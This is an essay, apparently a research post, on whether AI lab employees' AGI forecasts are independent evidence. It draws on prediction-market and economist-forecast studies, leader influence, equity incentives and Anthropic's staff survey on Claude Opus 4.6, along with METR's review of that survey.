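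- Employees hide their doubts from managers and give later dates when they answer anonymously.
- Nobody can name a result that would make them expect AGI later, or people treat both the success and the failure of a training run as good news for their forecast.
- Nobody has written a serious internal case for distant AGI, and employees believe that writing one would damage their standing.
- Forecasts grow more confident over the years, but the documents behind them all trace back to the same few experiments or people.

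Friendship, a shared mission and similar forecasts don't belong on the list, since cohesion has proved a poor predictor and good shared evidence also produces agreement. Each item on the list could also have an innocent explanation. For example, a lab might lack a paper on the possibility that AGI is distant because its researchers examined the idea years ago and found it weak, but then they should be able to say what they found. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing two teams that saw the same results, one whose leader gave a date first and one whose leader asked everyone else first. If the first team's forecasts were much closer to its leader's than the second team's were to its leader's, the observer would have measured the leader's influence without waiting to learn who was right.

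## Measured correlation among employees and professional forecasters

Nobody can score the insiders' AGI forecasts yet, but economists have scored many thousands of forecasts by people in comparable positions. Some were employees predicting the outcomes of their own company's projects. Others were professionals who had forecast economic growth or company profits for years. Because the outcomes are now known, researchers can measure how often these forecasters were wrong together.

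### Google's employees bet on Google

In 2005 Google opened internal prediction markets, where employees traded contracts that paid out if a particular event happened. A contract trading at 40% of its payout implied a 40% chance of the event. Employees traded with play money, which Google converted into raffle tickets each quarter. They could bet on how many people would use Gmail, whether a project would finish on time or whether Google would open an office in Russia. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied the trades of 1,463 employees up to September 2007.

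Prices were fairly accurate overall but too high for outcomes that were good for Google. In markets with two possible outcomes, the one better for the company traded at 46% on average but paid off in only about 20% of those trades. Google's share price more than tripled over the period, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap.

The optimism appeared only in forecasts of outcomes employees could influence, such as whether a product would launch on schedule. Employees were not too optimistic about demand for Google's products or about events outside the company. New hires were more optimistic than longer-serving colleagues. The bias was about 4.4 percentage points larger the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, but this effect soon faded. A rise in the share price can therefore push employees' forecasts in the same direction even if they don't discuss them.

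An employee who forecasts AGI is partly forecasting whether her own company's project will succeed, which resembles the questions on which Google's staff did worst. Google's traders became less biased over the two and a half years as they gained experience and saw hundreds of contracts settle, but AGI forecasters will not get that feedback.

Cowgill and colleagues also used data on where employees sat to test whether the buyer in each trade sat closer than the seller to people who already held the contract. An employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be the buyer if a colleague ten feet away held it. The effect weakened with distance along the same floor, but a five-foot wall between two desks made no difference. People on different floors traded no more alike than people in different cities.

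Google employees who sat near each other seem to have influenced each other's trades. Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days, so researchers could test whether this influence or managers seating like-minded people together explained the correlation. Employees' trades matched the trading positions of their current neighbours and of their neighbours three months earlier, but hardly matched those of people who would sit near them three months later. People who turned to each other for professional advice also traded alike, while friendship made little difference.

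These results measure agreement, not shared error, and they do not provide an estimate of ρ. Neighbours may have agreed because they passed on good information. The study suggests why sitting close together mattered more than working together. Many of the questions had little to do with the traders' jobs, so people discussed them mainly when talking took no effort. The date of AGI is a similar question for most lab employees, who talk about it without having to forecast it for work. A journalist interviewing ten people at a lab would probably learn more if they worked on ten different floors than if they sat in the same row.

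### Employees against the company's experts

A group with biased, correlated judgments can still forecast better than the alternative. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared employee prediction markets with company experts' forecasts at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries.

| Question | Market's squared error compared with the expert's |
|---|---|
| Ford: weekly sales of six vehicle lines | 26% lower |
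| Google: demand for its products | 27% lower |
| Koch: economic figures, divided into ranges | 8% lower |
| Koch: economic figures, above or below a threshold | 9% lower |

Ford's experts were the strongest benchmark, because the company planned its production around their forecasts. But the Ford comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the experts were knowledgeable employees who had chosen the ranges or thresholds for the contracts, perhaps without much effort.

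Squared error converts directly into an effective number of forecasts. Ford's market was as precise as an average of 1.35 independent experts, and Google's was as precise as an average of 1.4. Hundreds of employees had useful knowledge that one expert lacked, but together they improved on that expert's forecast by less than adding a second, independent expert would have.

Google's records also show that members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to bet on success but did not earn better returns than other traders. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters, most of whom had no stake in the project, were less optimistic and made more money. Applied to an AI lab, this would mean giving more weight to an experienced engineer on another team than to the people training the next model.

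In another Ford market, employees bet on which proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would appeal to focus groups. Traders gave many of the features that divided employees a substantial chance, but none of those features won enough support from the focus groups. More traders from the same company would not have corrected this shared error. Koch's markets, which covered outside events such as inflation and commodity prices, had almost no bias from the start.

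Markets can also let staff disagree with their leaders. Google's management missed its goal of hiring a certain senior executive for six quarters in a row, as traders had expected. One leader joked to the whole company about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the search, which succeeded that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior management had a market shut down or restricted after traders forecast trouble for a project.

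An AI lab would have trouble running a market on AGI itself. Google's contracts settled within a quarter, and few people will trade carefully for a raffle ticket they might not receive until 2035. The lab could run markets on nearer milestones, such as whether its next model will pass a particular test, but many of those milestones are secret. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price because the market prices would have been inside information.

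### What employee reviews predict

Review sites such as Glassdoor also show what employees think of their companies' prospects. T. Clifton Green and colleagues found in 2019 that companies whose employee ratings had improved later earned higher stock returns than companies whose ratings had fallen. Reviews by current employees accounted for most of the effect. Huang, Li and Markov (2020) studied a more direct forecast, in which employees say whether they expect their company's business to get better or worse over the next six months. The average answer helped predict the company's later performance, especially poor performance. It was more informative when it came from a larger and more varied group of employees.

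Employees of the same company can know something that investors don't, and surveying more of them can help. But these studies compare companies, or the same company at different times. If employees everywhere overrate their employers by the same amount, the comparison removes that bias. The bias remains when an outsider takes a lab's forecast of 2029 at face value. A change in the staff's average date, or a gap between two labs' dates, may be more informative than the date itself.

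### Estimating the correlation from past forecasts

None of these studies gives a value for ρ, but anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can estimate it. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, worked out how, using the split between shared and individual error described earlier. The shared part moves all the forecasts together, so it has no effect on the variance among them, $D$. The squared error of the group's average, $SE$, contains all of the shared part and, with $N$ forecasters, one $N$th of the individual part. The variance of the shared error, $C$, the total variance of one forecaster's error, $V$, and the correlation are therefore

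$$C = SE-\frac{D}{N}, \qquad V = C+D, \qquad \rho = \frac{C}{V}$$

Suppose ten employees forecast when an AI system will reach some milestone. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of one year, so $D$ is 1, and their average is two years too early, so $SE$ is 4. Then $C$ is 3.9, $V$ is 4.9 and ρ is about 0.80. The ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number.

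This estimate depends heavily on how the one event turned out. The next table keeps the same ten forecasts and changes only the outcome.

| The average misses by | Estimated ρ | Ten forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 1 year | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 0.94 | 1.1 |

Until the milestone arrives, an observer cannot tell which row applies, because the forecasts are equally close together in all four. Close agreement may mean that everyone is accurate or that everyone has made the same large error. For this reason, Barron and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating the spread of forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. In fact, if individual accuracy stays the same, a wider spread means a more accurate average, because more of the error differs between forecasters and cancels out.

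One event is also not enough to estimate ρ, because chance affects how far the average forecast misses. Suppose the true correlation in the example is 0.80 and the average forecast's errors are normally distributed. A single event would then give an estimate between −0.09 and 0.94 nine times in ten. With forty separate events, that range would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.85. A lab could collect that many within a couple of years by asking the same staff for several forecasts a month about things such as test scores, release dates and the results of training runs. The events would have to be reasonably unrelated, since forty forecasts about one delayed model would all be wrong for the same reason.

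If everyone in the group tends to predict dates that are too early, that bias increases $SE$ and looks like correlation, but if some people predict too early and others too late, their biases increase $D$ and can hide correlation. A long record of forecasts solves both problems. Copying is harder to deal with, because when forecasters follow their colleagues, it is difficult to separate shared information from private information. Barron and colleagues do not settle how much this distorts the result.

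### How correlated economists and analysts are

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run a quarterly survey of professional forecasters since 1968. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used it to see how quickly an average forecast improves as more economists are added. Each survey had 38 participants on average. For each quarter, they drew 30,000 random groups of each size from one to twenty and recorded how far each group's average missed the actual figure. They then found the correlation between economists' errors that best matched the pattern. The typical misses below are in percentage points of annualised growth or inflation.

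| Forecast | Error correlation | One economist misses by | Average of 5 | Average of 15 | 38 economists are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.80 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.83 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.58 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adding more economists after the fifth helped little. On growth, all 38 forecasters together were barely more useful than one, even though they mostly work for different organisations and their careers depend partly on forecasting well.

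The study also supports using the effective-number formula for real groups, whose members differ in accuracy and in how correlated they are. Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the right average result for randomly chosen groups if ρ is the average covariance between pairs divided by the average variance. A particular group may do much better or worse than that average.

A correlation of 0.8 can arise without economists copying each other, because a surprise can make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even those who have never met. Economists tended to overestimate growth at the start of recessions, most of all in the Covid pandemic, which almost nobody could have forecast a quarter earlier. Similarly, a war that cut off the supply of chips would make every forecast of an early AGI date wrong.

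A researcher would need outsiders' forecasts on the same questions to separate the effect of the workplace from such surprises. If colleagues' errors had a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.80 with outsiders' errors, working together would explain little of the correlation among colleagues. If the correlation with outsiders' errors were 0.3, most of the colleagues' shared error would come from inside the lab.

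Stock analysts' forecasts of company profits become less correlated as the outcome approaches, presumably because the analysts learn different things about the company in the meantime. Barron and colleagues cite a 1998 working paper by Byard, which found that private information made up 20% of the total precision of analysts' information a year before a company announced its annual earnings, and 56% just before. If all analysts are equally well informed, those shares imply correlations of 0.80 and 0.44. However many analysts followed the company, together they would be worth at most 1.25 independent forecasts at the start of the year and 2.3 at the end.

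If the correlation among AI forecasts also rises with the forecast horizon, a correlation measured on forecasts about next quarter's models will understate the correlation among AGI forecasts. An employee may know much that her colleagues don't about a training run that ends next month. She is less likely to have private evidence about 2032, so her forecast for that year will rest mostly on what everyone at the lab has seen. The pattern is not universal, however, since the economists' growth forecasts were about as correlated one quarter ahead as four quarters ahead.

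Analysts' careers also give them a reason to agree. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Even when they were equally accurate, inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, and their forecasts stayed closer to it. This pattern fits theories of reputational herding and suggests that agreement from a junior employee, who has more to lose by standing out, is weaker evidence than agreement from a senior one.

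### Correcting for shared information

A listener who knows that forecasts overlap can try to remove the overlap. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, note that earlier researchers have proposed doing this with two kinds of extra information, past data and people's beliefs about each other's answers.

Kay-Yut Chen, Leslie Fine and Bernardo Huberman tested a version of the second idea at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in 2004. In their experiments, where some information was private and some was public, participants bet on the outcome and also played a game that rewarded them for matching other people's bets. Only public information helps in a matching game, so the researchers could use those bets to infer what everybody knew and adjust for it. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than an ordinary market's. But the researchers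 controlled who knew what and could calculate the right probability. A lab that tried this with AGI would have to pay people for matching each other as well as for being right, and only the matching bets could be settled soon.

Surveys can get similar information with one extra question. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017 that surveys ask people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they expect to agree. Under their method, the best answer is the one that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority holds it. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so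 "no" is more popular than people predict.

An example using numbers from the same paper shows how this could work at a lab. Suppose staff think "AGI by 2030" is equally likely to be true or false, and know that 80% of them would say yes if it were true and 70% would say yes if it were false. Someone who leans yes will then predict that 75.3% of colleagues say yes, and someone who leans no will predict 74%. If the survey finds 80%, yes is more popular than predicted and is probably right. If it finds 70%, yes is less popular than predicted and the answer is probably no, even though most staff said yes. A majority vote would give yes in both cases.

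Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that their rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about topics such as state capitals, artwork prices and the diagnosis of skin lesions. McCoy and Prelec turned the rule into a statistical model that also estimates how likely each answer is, and report that the model performed well on data from seven studies.

Any lab could easily add the rule to a staff survey, but its assumptions would be very hard to meet for a question about AGI. Respondents need some idea of how opinion would differ if the truth were different, and employees may have no idea how many colleagues would believe AGI was near if it were in fact far away. The rule also needs many independent respondents. In the example, a survey of a hundred people would give the wrong answer about one time in eight, and a survey of a thousand almost never would. Those figures assume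 that people's leanings are independent once the truth is fixed. If a persuasive presentation had swayed half the staff the week before, a thousand answers would be no more reliable than a few.

Asa Palley and Jack Soll adapted the idea to numerical estimates in 2019. They ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. In the earlier case, a hundred insiders have one shared chart and equally informative private signals. If the chart points to 2030 and the private signals point to 2036 on average, the insiders' forecasts will average 2033. Their guesses about their colleagues' forecasts will average mid-2031, because they will give more weight to the chart, the one thing they know their colleagues have seen.

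The two averages differ by a year and a half, which shows that the private evidence suggests a later date than the chart does. In the simplest version of Palley and Soll's method, the listener moves the average forecast another year and a half away from the guesses, to mid-2034. A listener who also knew that the chart and each private signal were equally informative could work back to 2036, very close to the best estimate. The simple version generally beat a plain average in Palley and Soll's tests. Like the popularity rule, it requires only one more survey question, and it fails if employees are poor judges of what their colleagues think.

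Correction formulas can also make estimates worse when people don't reason as the formula assumes. In a large study by Kong and colleagues, participants estimated probabilities from a base rate, such as how common a disease is, and a piece of new evidence. Some ignored the base rate, some used it correctly, and others mostly just reported it. Across the whole sample, a simple average beat the formulas that Kong and colleagues had designed to correct for double counting, though some of the formulas did better among people who gave the base rate too little weight. Satopää adds that a simple average works well when forecasters rely on very similar information, because it then neglects little private evidence. If a lab's staff all rely only on the same chart, no formula for combining their forecasts can add information that isn't in the chart.

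Kong and colleagues' theoretical result suggests another way to question insiders. Two experts' forecasts can be easier to combine if each expert gives the base rate only half its proper weight, because the base rate then counts once in total. With a hundred employees, each would have to give the information they all share a hundredth of its proper weight, which nobody could do by intuition. An interviewer could instead ask each employee how far her own evidence has moved her from the lab's standard view, then add up the movements and count the standard view once.

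The simplest remedy is to collect forecasts before people discuss them. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, asking more people improved the average most before they had seen each other's answers, but the average was more accurate afterward, so a lab should record both rounds. To collect the first round on a new question, such as how a planned training run will turn out, managers only need to send the survey before the meeting.

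Current staff have discussed AGI timelines for years, so a survey can't recover what each of them would have forecast alone. But a lab could ask new recruits for an AGI date before they start work and again six months later, and ask the same of a matched group of people who had turned down an offer. If the recruits moved towards the lab's usual date and the others didn't, either the lab's private evidence or their colleagues' influence had changed their minds. Asking the recruits what they had seen in those six months would help show which.

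## What employees of one AI lab share

No AI company is known to have compared its recruits with people who turned down its offers. The best evidence comes from current and former staff and from company documents. It shows fairly well what employees see at work, what their leaders tell them, what they own and what they may not discuss, but it shows much less about how these things change their forecasts. Most of the effects described below are therefore inferences.

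### What a lab job reveals

In 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the estimate, mentioned earlier, that lab access is worth about two and a half months of foresight. He compared a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that would show him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months, and asked how far ahead it would have to show him for the two to be equally valuable to him. According to Buck and Anders, he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to survey lab staff properly.

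The estimate covers information that helps make AI go well, which differs somewhat from information about when AGI will arrive. Shlegeris thinks the most important things insiders know are how companies train models to behave safely and how they respond when something goes wrong. Seeing new models before the public does matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive, and the length of this head start has varied. OpenAI finished the main training stage of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Shlegeris expects insiders' head start to grow again if AI speeds up one lab's research so much that the lab no longer needs to release its best models to stay ahead of competitors.

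His figure suggests a rough limit on how far an insider's AGI date should differ from a well-connected outsider's. Suppose the outsider typically moves her date four months earlier or later over any two and a half months. Lab access would then usually explain a gap of about four months between her and an employee who reasons as she does. If she says 2033 and the employee says 2028, most of the gap probably has another cause, such as different interpretations of the same public results. There are exceptions, since an employee who saw o1 early might have had good reason to change her date by years. But insiders also miss things. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most staff at American labs had expected.

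Employees of a lab share much of their information, because everyone who tries a new model sees roughly the same abilities. But labs also keep secrets from their own staff. Shlegeris, an outside researcher, guesses that a technical employee is more than halfway between him and the company's chief executive in how much they know, which still leaves a good deal that the employee never hears. This secrecy makes each employee's forecast less accurate, but it also gives employees different evidence, since someone on a secret project knows things that other teams don't.

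Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described these barriers in *Reflections on OpenAI*, a post on calv.info. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and the company split its internal messages across several workspaces with different permissions. Even so, he regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff. The company followed social media so closely that a friend joked that it "runs on twitter vibes". Employees therefore learned about their own company partly from sources that outsiders could also read.

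French-Owen also describes a good deal of independent thinking. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Researchers chose their own projects, and unrelated teams often arrived at the same idea. Employees had built three or four prototypes of Codex, the coding agent he helped to launch, before the company decided to release one. The builders of each prototype had apparently concluded that the models were ready for a coding agent. Their agreement is better evidence than one team's opinion, but they were all judging OpenAI's own models, so every team could have made the same mistake if those models seemed more capable than they were.

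French-Owen warns readers not to treat OpenAI as a monolith, because people's goals and viewpoints varied greatly by department and tenure. Someone who could interview two employees should therefore probably choose people from different departments who joined in different years. His account covers only what one engineer saw in about a year. He left on good terms and thought he might go back, which gave him some reason to be kind, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the differences of opinion.

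### The chief executive's date

In the public summary of its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. In the submission itself, the company wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). An employee who repeats the company's date could mean that powerful AI has at least even odds of emerging by then, as the summary suggests, or perhaps a one-in-five chance, which would fit the submission's wording.

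Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* As far as he knew, no other AI company had an official date for AGI. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast was still the company's view. Greenblatt was willing to attribute it to Clark, Amodei and the company, but cautioned that this did not mean most employees shared it. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and proposed waiting until July 2027 before calling it clearly wrong.

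Most of Anthropic's employees could have read the forecast before they applied. The company had fewer than 1,000 staff at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026), and 2,500 in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By November 2026 it had 5,300, so more than half had worked there for less than ten months. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to join a lab, so some of their agreement with Amodei probably began before they met him.

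After joining Anthropic, employees hear from Amodei often. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he spends a third or more of his time on company culture. Every two weeks he talks to staff for an hour about the company, the AI industry and geopolitics, using a three- or four-page document. Employees call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, and a large fraction of them attend. Between talks he answers questions and posts his thoughts on the company's messaging system. At OpenAI, too, French-Owen saw senior executives join staff discussions regularly. It is reasonable to infer that such talks and posts pull employees' predicted AGI dates towards their leader's, though only the talks and posts themselves are documented.

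A simple model shows how strong the pull would have to be to matter. Suppose each employee's stated date is an average of the leader's date, with weight $w$, and a date of her own, with weight $1-w$. If all the original dates have independent errors of the same typical size, the error correlation between any two employees is

$$\rho = \frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

| Weight on the leader's date | Error correlation | Any number of employees are worth at most |
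|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 82 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 33% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 |

If employees give their leader's date a tenth of the weight, his influence hardly matters to someone who interviews twenty of them, but if they give it half, a third interview adds almost nothing. The real ceilings are lower than those in the table because employees' own dates also rest partly on shared information.

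The way Amodei presents his views could reduce the damage. He says he tells staff plainly what is going wrong as well as what is going right. If he also gives the reasons for his forecast date, employees can look for flaws in them instead of deferring to him. But he also told his interviewer that Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, and that he wants everyone to feel the mission. Employees chosen and encouraged this way may be easier for him to convince than outsiders.

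The leader's influence would be easiest to measure when he changes his mind. If Amodei publicly moved his date by two years and his staff moved theirs within weeks, while outsiders using the same models kept theirs, he would be the most likely cause. Patel (2026), introducing *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in February, described him as thinking that AGI was "just a few years away", which is vaguer than the official forecast.

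An employee who doubts that AI progress will be fast now also disagrees with the company's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that the core of its plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Someone whose job depends on that plan may find it awkward to argue at work that AGI is decades away.

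### What shares do to a forecast

According to Anthropic (2026), its shares were due to start trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of 83 dollars. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) estimated that employees held shares worth 232 billion dollars at that price, or about 44 million each. A few early hires raise the average. IANS estimated that about 2,800 employees held more than ten million dollars and around 600 held more than a hundred million, so the typical employee held somewhat more than ten million.

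Owning shares should push employees' forecasts towards earlier dates, because investors will presumably pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. But most staff probably aren't deliberately trying to raise the share price. An employee with the average holding would gain 44,000 dollars if her forecast raised the price by 0.1%, but that would require adding 1.5 billion dollars to the company's value. Few engineers could do that with a remark on a podcast, though a chief executive might. More likely, owning shares makes employees more inclined to sincerely discount bad news about the company, as in Bénabou's model of groupthink.

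Employees of the same lab all hold shares in it, which gives them a shared bias. A researcher could test for this bias by checking whether employees with larger holdings give earlier dates for AGI. The result would be hard to interpret, because the largest holders mostly joined earliest, when fewer people thought AGI was near. They might have given early dates even if their shares were worthless.

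Share sales are weak evidence about whether employees believe what they say about AGI timelines. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company announced its 2026 earnings. Some had already sold privately, according to the news report *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Even an employee who thinks her company will soon build AGI might sell because nearly all her wealth is in one company, because she wants to give money away, or because she fears that AGI will go so badly that she should spend the money now.

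Sales would reveal even less under a rule that Anthropic considered before the listing. According to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*, all staff would have to sell on schedules that fix the timing, amount and price in advance. The rule would stop employees from timing their sales to a burst of excitement about AGI, but they would still gain from a high price over the years.

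The listing also gives Anthropic's employees a reason to name later AGI dates, or none. The company's June 2026 announcement of its draft filing gave no price or number of shares, and cited the securities rule it was made under. *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, notes that managers must be careful about financial predictions while a company is going public. Once the shares trade, shareholders who sue might also cite a confident AGI date that turned out wrong. Mowshowitz thought the filing was written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible, but *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it still warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Anthropic's staff have said less about AGI dates since mid-2026, legal advice is at least as likely a reason as a change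 of mind.

Hiring can weaken the financial bias while strengthening a bias toward early forecasts. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question should discourage people who mainly want to get rich. Those who remain are probably more committed to the mission, which makes most sense to someone who thinks powerful AI is coming soon. Employees' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive could therefore be less affected by money but just as similar to each other.

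### Contracts and the cost of disagreeing

Confidentiality rules let an employee state a conclusion but often not the evidence for it. She may give a journalist a forecast of 2029 but be unable to mention the training run that persuaded her. Exciting and disappointing results are equally secret, so this doesn't bias forecasts toward earlier or later dates. But listeners can't tell whether ten employees are relying on ten results or one, so they can't correct for the overlap.

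A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit paperwork used to include one, which employees might not learn about until they left. Anthropic also used such terms in some agreements, but said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. These promises could silence people at both ends of the range of forecasts, because a former employee criticises the company by saying either that its main research bet is failing or that AGI is two years away and the company isn't ready. The remaining public statements would then look more alike than the staff's real opinions.

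OpenAI staff describe dissent as less risky than outsiders tend to assume. French-Owen writes that leaders there mostly rose by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that the best ideas tended to win. Another OpenAI employee didn't need a taboo to explain why colleagues still disagree so much about whether AI could kill everyone. In this employee's view, most people have other things to care about, and a company that doubles in size every year fills up with groups of recruits who keep the habits of their previous employers. The same employee thought that those who left over such risks had mostly felt sidelined or unhappy, and could think of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on these concerns.

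These remarks concern extinction rather than dates, but they suggest that working together doesn't automatically produce one opinion. They also suggest that if people who feel sidelined keep leaving a lab, those who remain will agree more, even if nobody is punished or changes their mind. The effect on the average date is uncertain. People who leave because they fear AI probably expect AGI soon, so their departure would make the remaining staff's average later. Losing researchers who leave because they doubt that current methods will work would make it earlier.

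Employees may also adjust the AGI dates they give publicly for political reasons, although direct evidence of this is scarce. Someone who wants stricter regulation has a reason to make AGI sound close, while a colleague who worries that such talk will bring heavy-handed rules may prefer to make it sound distant or avoid the subject. Unlike the incentive from owning company shares, these motives differ between colleagues, so their effects should partly cancel out in a large enough group.

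### What crosses between labs

Employees of rival labs are not a good source of independent forecasts, because the labs' staff are closely connected and people who change jobs take their view of AGI with them. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, according to his host at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event. French-Owen saw so many engineers move from Meta to OpenAI that parts of OpenAI's systems resembled Meta's. In 2025 Meta hired several leading OpenAI researchers, including a co-creator of ChatGPT and a co-creator of its voice mode, reportedly with nine-figure pay packages, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*.

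Employees also hear news from friends at other labs. Buck Shlegeris and Anders write that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that Shlegeris often hears the best gossip about one lab from friends at another. Such rumours can make staff at two labs rely on the same evidence without knowing it. Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. He doesn't say whether each lab discovered the laws through its own experiments or word spread from one lab, and their agreement would count as separate confirmations only in the first case.

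Some information does stay inside one lab. OpenAI said little about how it had trained models to reason step by step, and Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. For a while, then, OpenAI's researchers had, without realising it, evidence about future progress that their rivals lacked. Shlegeris thinks that little important information has been common knowledge across the frontier labs without also being public. If so, researchers at rival labs share mostly public information and some gossip, and most of the private evidence behind their forecasts is specific to each lab.

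Their financial interests also differ. An Anthropic employee gains if Anthropic builds AGI soon, but might lose if Google does it first. Her shares therefore give her a reason to be optimistic about her own lab rather than about AI in general. If she says that a competitor's unreleased model is ahead of anything at Anthropic, she is speaking against her interest, so her claim deserves more weight than the same praise for her own company's model.

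Someone who has worked at two labs is harder to assign to one. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic last year may still forecast the date she settled on at OpenAI, in which case she is closer to being another OpenAI forecaster. An interviewer could ask what date she would have given on her last day at OpenAI and what, if anything, she has seen since then that changed it.

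## Surveys of AI lab staff and of outside forecasters

Interviews with individual employees don't show how many of their colleagues would agree. That requires asking many employees the same question, as Anthropic has done while deciding what precautions its new models need. Anthropic asked whether its latest model could do a junior researcher's job, rather than when AGI would arrive. The question is relevant because many short AGI forecasts assume that AI will soon do AI research.

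### Sixteen employees and one threshold

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's safety policy requires a detailed argument that the risks are under control once a model reaches that level. The company's automated tests of research ability could no longer show that the model was below it, because the model passed most of them. Anthropic asked the staff whether it was more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software.

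Eleven of the sixteen said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, but not the other eleven. It said that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

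METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked this evidence. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

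The survey's wording may also have encouraged staff to answer no. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs to the safety decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this phrase might lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest one was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%. If all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same zero. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that even a 10% chance should have been enough to trigger the stricter rules. Surveying a thousand employees with the same options wouldn't have helped, because their answers would have been the same whether they all put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for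 a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

### Whether the follow-ups changed people's minds

People may find it harder to tell a colleague something unwelcome in conversation than on a form. METR said it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of what was said. Mowshowitz wondered whether the company had in effect reminded them how important it was not to say yes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, didn't expect the model to be dangerous but saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure", in a comment Mowshowitz quotes earlier in the same review.

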